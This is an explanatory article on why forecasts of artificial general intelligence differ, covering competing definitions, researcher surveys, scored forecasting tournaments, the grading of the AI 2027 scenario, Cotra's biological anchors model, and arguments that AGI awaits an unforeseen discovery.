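# Forecasting the arrival of artificial general intelligence: why timelines are hard to predict and what would signal a breakthrough

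## What a forecast of AGI predicts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds capable humans across most intellectual work. The phrase goes back at least to 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in a paper on nanotechnology and international security to describe systems that rival the human brain and could do essentially any industrial or military job that requires human intelligence. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that several AI companies have since declared that they intend to build AGI. Researchers, companies and forecasting websites publish estimates, known as timelines, of when it will arrive.

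These estimates differ by decades. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from people defining AGI differently, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report that language models largely drafted and staff then checked. Definitions don't explain all of it, because colleagues with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

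In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of human labour. Machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to defend as a belief about when these events will happen. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. But *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, quotes the question as asking when all occupations become "fully automatable". That wording concerns what machines could do, not whether anyone has deployed them, so some of the gap probably comes from the phrasing.

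### Some vocabulary

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple arithmetic units, with millions or billions of adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training sets these numbers automatically. The computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next fragment of text in a vast body of writing, which also teaches it to answer questions, write and program. Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of a ready-made right answer. The model attempts a task, a checker grades the attempt, and training makes the steps behind high-scoring attempts more likely.

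Training computation is the total arithmetic used to train a model. People in the field call it "compute", a word that also covers the chips and data centres. Running a finished model is called inference and takes further computation. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models.

### From a word to a question

No one can answer "When will AGI arrive?" without first specifying what counts as AGI, how anyone will decide that it exists, and which futures the forecast covers. "Human-level" is too vague a definition. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ widely in education, culture and access to tools, and that there is no standard list of tasks for comparing them with a machine.

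*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is the most careful attempt to close these gaps. In it, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI specialists, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records about a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, measured against human performance in 2025, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The question resolves positively if more than half of the panel agrees before 2100 that such a system exists. However, a footnote to the same post defines AGI differently, as beating *top* human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar on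 skill and a vaguer one on breadth.

Not every definition of AGI requires the system to be on sale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a framework from Google DeepMind researchers that leaves deployment out, because legal, ethical or safety concerns can keep a capable system off the market. If a company kept such a system in its own data centre for a year before selling it, AGI would arrive a year earlier under this framework than under a definition that requires the system to be on sale.

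Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from anyone who cares to make them, takes another route and replaces the broad standard with a handful of tests. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* is the question that the site now labels "weakly general AI". It asks for one system that can:

- pass a Turing test of the Loebner silver prize type, a typed conversation in which judges try to tell machine from person;
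- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense settles what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the SAT mathematics exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

The site's "first general AI system" question sets harder tests. A copy on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio in which the judges actively try to unmask the machine; assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware; score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in a broad question-answering benchmark; and reach 90% accuracy at the first attempt on interview-level programming problems. In both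 questions the system must be "unified", which rules out a bundle of specialist programs. It should be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem.

Either question can be settled by a demonstration or by a credible statement from the developers. If a case is contested, the question's author and two experts he chooses can decide it by vote. The official arrival date is the day the system is first publicly described, so if a company kept its AGI secret, the official date would be later than the actual one.

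The AI Futures Project has mostly dropped the term AGI and forecasts a series of milestones instead. An automated coder can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. A superhuman AI researcher can replace the researchers as well. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place this milestone roughly where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For its model, the group turned this last definition into a thought experiment. The system qualifies if, brought to the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation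 in ~2032* (2026) forecasts a different milestone, the near-complete automation of AI research, and does not forecast how fast progress would go afterwards.

Each approach has a drawback. Anyone can check whether a robot has built a toy Ferrari, but the task has little practical use, and developers could train a system to pass the four tests without making it useful for much else. The AI Futures thresholds are closer to what people want to know, but nobody can test them by putting a future system into today's economy. The panel can hold its vote, but the result will measure opinion.

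### One system, several verdicts

An AI system could be superb at mathematics and programming, converse well and know most of what is in print, yet be unable to learn a job the way a new employee does. After three months, it would be no better at the job than on its first day, except for what it could look up in its own notes.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching a well-educated adult across ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 scored 57, with all 10 points for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. A later system with full marks on everything except memory storage would score 90, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this would overstate the abilities of a machine with "a form of 'amnesia'".

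Two other definitions are looser. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI as systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

| Definition | Does the system qualify? | Reason |
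|---|---|---|
| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No | It reaches 90 points at most, and AGI means 100. |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | Probably not | It must succeed in every non-physical occupation, and some depend on months of getting to know clients or an organisation. |
| "Weakly general AI" (Metaculus) | Quite possibly | The longest test is 100 hours of a video game. |
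| "First general AI system" (copy on Manifold) | Only with robotics | No test lasts months; the model car is the obstacle. |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | Plausibly | Good notes may be enough for programming work. |
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | Open | Research judgement may or may not need long experience. |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (AI Futures Project) | Probably not | Many remote jobs involve learning on the job, though three months of preparation would help. |
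| OpenAI's charter | Unclear | Nobody has listed the work that makes up "most". |
| $100 billion in profits | Possibly | A narrow product can earn that much. |

Several of these verdicts depend on whether engineering can make up for a model's inability to learn as it works. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks it might, through a combination of large file systems, frequent retraining, and lessons pooled from every deployed copy. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and expect that using very long inputs in place of memory will fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

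*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly tested a claim that AGI had already arrived. Definitions based on task performance could confirm the claim if the tasks were chosen favourably. Economic definitions left it undecided without evidence that AI was replacing labour on a broad scale, and definitions based on human psychology or learning efficiency did not confirm it. The paper takes seriously the objection that the stricter definitions set the wrong standard, since a machine that already does most of an educated adult's paid work should not also need an adult's memory. That view is reasonable for someone interested in jobs. Because the answer depends on the definition, a forecast made under one definition cannot be judged right or wrong under another.

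### Reading the distribution

Even when the question is precisely defined, a forecaster cannot name a year with any confidence, and giving only a date hides that uncertainty. A forecast should instead be a probability distribution that gives, for each year, the chance that AGI will have arrived by then. The median is the year in which that chance reaches 50%, so a forecaster with a median of 2050 thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by then. The median may not be the most likely single year. A 5 to 95% range leaves a 5% chance before its first year and another 5% after its last, so even a perfectly judged range will miss 10% of the time.

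These distributions are usually lopsided. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put his own estimate of the chance of AGI at 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. (He and his colleagues have since moved to earlier dates.) The first two dates are five years apart, while the last two are more than fifty years apart. There is limited room for AGI to arrive sooner than expected, but an unforeseen obstacle could delay it by decades.

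The long tail is also why forecasters quote medians and rarely averages. An old display of the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* showed a median of 2031, with the middle half of the probability between 2027 and 2042 and 2.3% after 2199. If all of that 2.3% were at the year 2200, moving it to 3200 would raise the average by 23 years and leave the median unchanged.

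The conditions attached to a forecast can change its numbers as much as the definition of AGI does. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives an 80% chance that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100 and, *if that happens*, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. A headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out the 20% chance that the century ends without AGI. Multiplying by 0.8 to account for it gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, passing 50% around 2057. These figures are rough, because medians of many people's answers do not multiply exactly, but the overall chances are certainly lower than the conditional ones.

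The median also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across all of the panel's questions, about half of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between experts.

Lifland and colleagues attach a different condition. They expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", so their forecast excludes futures in which governments or companies hold development back. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance of such an AI by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and think a slowdown 30% likely. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%, which makes arrival by the end of 2027 less likely than not. A reader who expects strong regulation would put the overall chance lower still.

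### Ideas, systems and products

A forecast date can also refer to different stages of a technology. A breakthrough is a new idea or result that makes possible a capability that more of the same work would not have produced. The usual example in recent AI is the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all large language models now use, although it is debatable how far older designs would have got with more computation. An incremental advance is a small improvement to an existing method, such as moving the step that rescales the numbers inside each transformer layer, which made deep networks easier to train. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, was an engineered system that combined known ideas with a great deal of data, computation and labour. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, was a widely used product that reached 100 million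 users within two months, according to Sarma and colleagues.

Someone who forecast "the arrival of capable language AI" in 2016 could thus have been right by naming 2017, 2020 or 2022. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about AGI. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct, because the computer scientist is dating a capability and the economist is dating its consequences.

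The superhuman AI researcher is a system that could exist inside a single company before the public hears of it, whereas the expert panel's AGI is a product with a price. Forecasters using any of the definitions above are not predicting the date of a breakthrough. AGI may still need an idea that nobody has had, but forecasters can account for that possibility only indirectly, by assigning more probability to the late years and to "not this century".

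## How past forecasts of AI have fared

### Early predictions

Researchers began predicting human-level AI almost as soon as the field existed. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its founders, wrote that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Both things happened nearly thirty years late. An automated prover settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

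The broader predictions did worse. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky of MIT expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

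Famous failed forecasts are a poor sample because people remember them for having failed. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for a better sample in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They started with 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, kept the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, and reduced each to a single year. More than a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which is convenient for a forecaster because it's close enough to interest people but too far off for anyone to check soon. They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, but the data didn't support it.

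Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, that experts' predicted dates looked just like non-experts', came from misreading a spreadsheet. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reported that the column they had read as marking experts recorded the kind of reasoning behind each prediction. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. In AI Impacts' corrected version of the dataset, people working specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, and people who volunteered a prediction in public gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys.

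### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid relying on volunteered predictions by asking people who had not planned to make one. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2025) surveyed several groups of experts for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. The median estimate was a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would be developed around 2040 to 2050.

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, polling researchers four times. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the first two rounds went to authors at two large machine learning conferences. The questions have hardly changed since, so the answers are fairly comparable. In 2016, respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2061, 45 years later.

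| Survey taken | Respondents | 50% chance: machines better at every task | Years away | 50% chance: every occupation automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The newest round appeared only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, describes how AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied. (Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 round, where VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives 2060.)

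The answers to the two questions in the table are still 56 years apart, down from 104 years in 2022. Developments in AI between 2016 and the end of 2024 moved the answer to the first question by 19 years, but changing the wording moves it by almost three times as much. The answer also depends on the format of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked some respondents for the year at which a given probability is reached and others for the probability at a given year, and the second format tends to give later dates.

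It is unclear whether the sample is biased toward earlier or later dates. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI researchers may be unusually optimistic about what their field can do. But the companies building the most advanced models now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its addresses, so their staff, who might well give earlier dates, are probably underrepresented. The respondents behind the 2042 figure also answered in December 2024, before the following two years of progress.

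The researchers' forecasts about mathematics already look doubtful. In the 2023 round, they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carried a million-dollar prize. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the median from the December 2024 round as about 2054. That seems late beside the 2042 forecast for AI outperforming humans at everything, though the two aren't strictly contradictory, since humans hadn't solved these problems either.

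In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians have not formally validated the solution, which Todd thinks could take years. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had produced with the company's model Claude. Inc. Russia reports that the original proof was more than 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical reasoning, and that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had completed a successful series of independent technical checks by 27 November. The institute that awards the prizes has not yet recognised the problem as solved. If either result holds, the median answer was more than 25 years too late.

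### Forecasts that were too slow

The early pioneers expected too much. Since about 2022 the measurable errors have mostly gone the other way.

The clearest evidence comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast risks to humanity and the technologies behind them. Some were experts in the subject, and others were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. One question was when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school pupils, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

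| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Better language models raised all four results together, so the outcomes were closer to one large surprise than to four, for both the superforecasters and the experts. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied a probability of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' forecasts about 1 in 500.

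The same forecasters expected too much of green technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology in general. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters from either group failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than a typical individual but showed no advantage over that rule.

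Todd extends the record to the autumn of 2026. He is partly judging his own side, having argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most over the following 18 months, and that AI experts underestimated it less. In August 2025 he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel predicted lower scores. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

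Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected the two companies' combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd says it had passed $100 billion by July.

He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and the new. He also misread low scores. If scores grow by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, though it looks much smaller on a chart.

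AI progress can nearly reach a year-end forecast before the survey collecting it has closed. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added a model with a time horizon of 3.1 hours at that success rate.

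Some forecasts have been close. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared one-year forecasts with results on several benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. For Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median was 20 points too low. Todd, one of the bolder members of another panel, expected only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The choice of forecasters can matter as much as how far ahead they are looking.

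Todd considers company leaders an exception because most of their forecasts were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted within six months took six to eighteen. Other assessments are harsher. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the most prominent public predictions, had settled five by early September and counted one as correct, the Olympiad medal. The incorrect predictions include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then.

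The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Observer (2026) quotes the head of Anthropic's coding product as saying in January 2026 that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. If that's right, Amodei's prediction came true for his own company within weeks of the deadline, although nobody had confirmed it for the rest of the industry. A ledger that marks predictions only as right or wrong counts a slightly late one as wrong. It also over-represents bold claims, and five cases are too few to show much about any forecaster.

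### The grading of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes, month by month, a path to AI that surpasses humans by the end of 2027, and includes enough numbers for others to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's creators, calculates how fast each measured quantity had moved compared with the scenario. A value of 1 means that the quantity moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast.

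Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall figure was about 0.65, but it depends on how the predictions are averaged. Giving each category of prediction equal weight produces values between 0.58 and 0.66, while giving each prediction equal weight produces a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. They prefer the lower figures. In July 2026 they added that newer data suggested about 0.75.

The scenario has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times the predicted pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to cause further delays, before counting any speed-up from AI doing the research.

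*AI 2027* was too slow in at least one respect. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by Todd's account. He counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts available, even though it predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, because most other forecasts were too slow by a wider margin. The scenario also described the path its creators thought most likely, and their median dates were later.

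They have since moved their own forecasts later, then earlier again. Observer reports that after the February grading, they put the likely arrival of AGI between 2029 and 2032. In November they returned to 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, mainly because of new evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

### Biological anchors and one wrong parameter

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, built the most elaborate AI forecast of the period before ChatGPT, a model now known as "biological anchors". It estimated when someone could afford to train an AI capable enough to transform the economy, and it shows how much a forecast can depend on a single number.

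Cotra's model starts with an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. Cotra used this to derive several estimates of how much computation it might take to train a transformative AI, ranging from the amount one brain performs between birth and adulthood to the amount all animal brains performed over the course of evolution. The requirement falls each year as researchers find more efficient algorithms, while the amount of computation a company can afford rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. In the model, transformative AI becomes possible once a company can afford the required computation. Cotra's median estimate for that date was around 2050.

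A simplified version shows why the rate of algorithmic progress matters so much. Let *G* be the gap in 2020 between required and affordable computation, counted in doublings. Let *a* be the number of times per year that affordable computation doubles, and *h* the number of times per year that the requirement halves. The wait in years is then

*T* = *G* / (*a* + *h*).

Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is 30 doublings, a factor of about a billion, and that affordable computation doubles every 18 months, so that *a* is 0.67. The only study of algorithmic progress that Cotra could draw on had found that the computation needed for an image-recognition task halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, with a halving every two to three years. Later work on language models by Epoch AI suggested a halving time nearer eight months.

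| Requirement halves every | *h* | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 0.4 | 28 years | 2048 |
| 16 months | 0.75 | 21 years | 2041 |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 14 years | 2034 |

Changing one input halves the wait, while everything about brains and budgets stays the same.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reached much the same diagnosis in his 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. He argued that the estimate of algorithmic progress was badly wrong and that, as far as he could tell, nearly everything else was more or less correct. In replies to readers, he added that Cotra's date would still have been far too late even if she had rounded the old study's figure up instead of down. The middle row of the table shows how that can happen.

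One reader suspected that social pressure might instead have more or less settled the answer in advance, and that with a better figure for algorithms, some other input would have shifted to keep the result respectable. The reader cited Cotra's later update, which listed about five changes that shortened her timeline, none of them a simple increase in that figure. So she did have room to get an earlier date. Alexander answered that no alternative study existed at the time and that looking into the details had made him doubt the theory. It's hard to see what could settle this, because a forecaster with several uncertain inputs can usually justify a range of dates, whether or not she is trying to.

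The model was wrong about how fast algorithms improve, which researchers can measure. Its 2050 date for AGI has not been proven wrong, because AGI has not arrived. Calling that date "too late" is a judgment based on what people now expect.

### What can be scored

A question about a benchmark specifies a test, a threshold and a deadline, and dozens of such questions resolve each year, so forecasters can score their answers. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The event in the Olympiad question happened, so the superforecasters' 2.3% scores (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

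AGI, by contrast, will arrive at most once, and people may still disagree afterwards about whether it has. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast of 40% or 60% was good, because both forecasts allow for either result. The 2022 tournament includes one AGI question with a near deadline, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he doesn't, both groups will score almost perfectly, with very little difference between them. The experts will score better if he does, but their forecast will still have been far off.

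Participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions by 2025 was essentially unrelated to their estimates of existential risk by 2100. The tournament has therefore not yet provided evidence that short-term accuracy shows whose long-term forecasts to trust. Those long-term estimates concerned catastrophe, so short-term accuracy may still be related to forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

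A more basic obstacle is inferring AI's effect on work from its benchmark scores. Todd and most other forecasters underestimated the mathematics scores but correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Someone who corrected for the first error by assuming that everything would happen sooner would have been wrong about the economy. Scores from the last few years are good evidence that forecasters underestimated the pace of benchmark progress, but much weaker evidence of how many more benchmarks AI has to beat before it can do most people's jobs.

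### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Several people have changed their forecasts since October. In November Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of this update but thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in late November, according to Inc. Russia. Alexander's own forecast, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, is slower.

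The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual review of AI and grades his previous predictions in each edition (Benaich, 2026, *The State of AI Report 2026*). Of last year's ten predictions, two were right, five were partly right and three were wrong. When a prediction has several conditions, Benaich grades it on all of them. The last of this year's nine predictions is both the boldest and the vaguest. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that it reads "AGI 2027" and comes with no definition, so it has no conditions to check.

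| Forecaster | Date | What is to arrive | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Portfolio) | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper than humans at every task | Science continues undisrupted | 50% by 2042 |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Arrival before 2100, to which experts give 80% | Median 2050; superforecasters 2047 |
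| Metaculus | Older reading, undated | "First general AI system", including the model car | None | Median 2031 |
| Alexander (Astral Codex Ten) | Undated | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | None | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| State of AI Report (Lee) | 8 October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | None | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
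| thezvi | 18 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | None | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Shane Legg (Inc. Russia) | Late November 2026 | AGI, not defined in the news report | None | 65% by 2028 |

Most of the earliest dates in the table are for a narrower milestone, the automation of AI research, or have no definition to check. But differences in definition don't explain the whole spread. The expert panel gave the latest date even though its definition leaves out physical work, while the researchers in the first row gave 2042 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Alexander's definition covers most office work, and his median is 16 years earlier than the panel's.

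Researchers also disagree about what AGI still requires. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. Some 22% said that AGI already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. But 52% said that reaching it would take a fundamental discovery, while 19% thought current methods were enough. At least 18% of this small sample must therefore have said both that AGI is here or at most five years away and that reaching it takes a fundamental discovery.

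## The argument that AGI waits on a discovery nobody can foresee

If AGI takes a fundamental discovery, as about half of the researchers in the Cybernews survey said, there may be no way to tell when it will arrive. The reasoning has three premises:

1. AGI requires at least one idea that nobody has had, or whose importance nobody has recognised.
2. Nobody can know the content of a future idea in advance.
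3. Nobody can know when an idea will arrive without knowing its content.

The argument claims that AGI requires a new idea, that nobody can foresee what that idea will be, and that nobody can therefore predict when it will come. If all three claims are true, nobody can predict when AGI will arrive. Researchers disagree strongly about the first claim. The second is close to a truism. The third is the weakest, although some famous episodes in the history of technology seem to support it.

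### The case for a missing idea

Ilya Sutskever helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current boom in 2012, and later co-founded OpenAI. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he says that researchers tried things to see what worked until about 2020, then scaled up a single recipe, pre-training, in which a large network learns to predict text. Scaling laws, formulas fitted to relate a model's error to its size, data and training computation, made this a safe investment because companies knew roughly what they would get for their money. But the supply of text is finite, and Sutskever doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He thinks the field has returned to an "age of research" with much bigger computers.

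Sutskever's main reason is that models generalise far worse than people. A model can do very well on hard tests, but when asked to fix a bug it can introduce a second one, and when asked to fix that one it can bring back the first. He compares such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A student who practises for 100 hours and also does very well will probably have the better career. He suspects that companies make the problem worse by designing their training tasks with the benchmarks in mind.

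People learn from much less data than models do, and one explanation is that evolution built the necessary knowledge into the brain. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us. He concludes that people probably have a better general method of learning, and that a machine can have one too because the brain does, unless neurons turn out to do more computation than most researchers think. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because mathematics may draw on much older abilities such as spatial reasoning.

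Sutskever distinguishes the missing idea from improvements such as value functions, which he expects to make training more efficient. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a model gets its score only after finishing a task. A value function would estimate partway through whether the attempt was going well, much as a chess player knows at once that losing a piece was bad. Sutskever says this would only achieve faster what developers can already achieve without it. He later clarified, according to The Decoder (2025), that scaling will keep improving models without stalling, but that "something important" will still be missing.

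Other prominent researchers name different gaps. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that a system trained mainly on text cannot acquire a working understanding of the physical world. In 2022 he proposed machines that would learn from video by predicting what happens next in abstract terms, since predicting every pixel is hopeless. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks fail on cases unlike their training data, and that the fix is to combine them with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI programs. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published a research plan in 2022 centered on agents that keep learning from experience.

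Each of these researchers already has a candidate for the missing idea and thinks the field undervalues it. Even Sutskever, who says he can't discuss the missing principle freely, says he has opinions about it. They have also given timelines. In 2024 LeCun expected human-level AI to take at least a decade and probably much more, Sutton gave a 25% chance that researchers would understand intelligence by 2030, and Sutskever told Patel that a system able to learn like a person was five to twenty years away. So the best-known believers in a missing idea mostly reject the conclusion that nothing can be said about when it will come. But their candidates differ so much that they can't all be right, which suggests that the field as a whole doesn't know what is missing.

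The figure sceptics cite most is from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), the AAAI surveyed the wider community in addition to convening 24 researchers, led by its president, Francesca Rossi, to review 17 topics. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who contributed to the review, told New Scientist that the vast investments in scaling had come without a comparable effort to understand what was going on, according to TechSpot.

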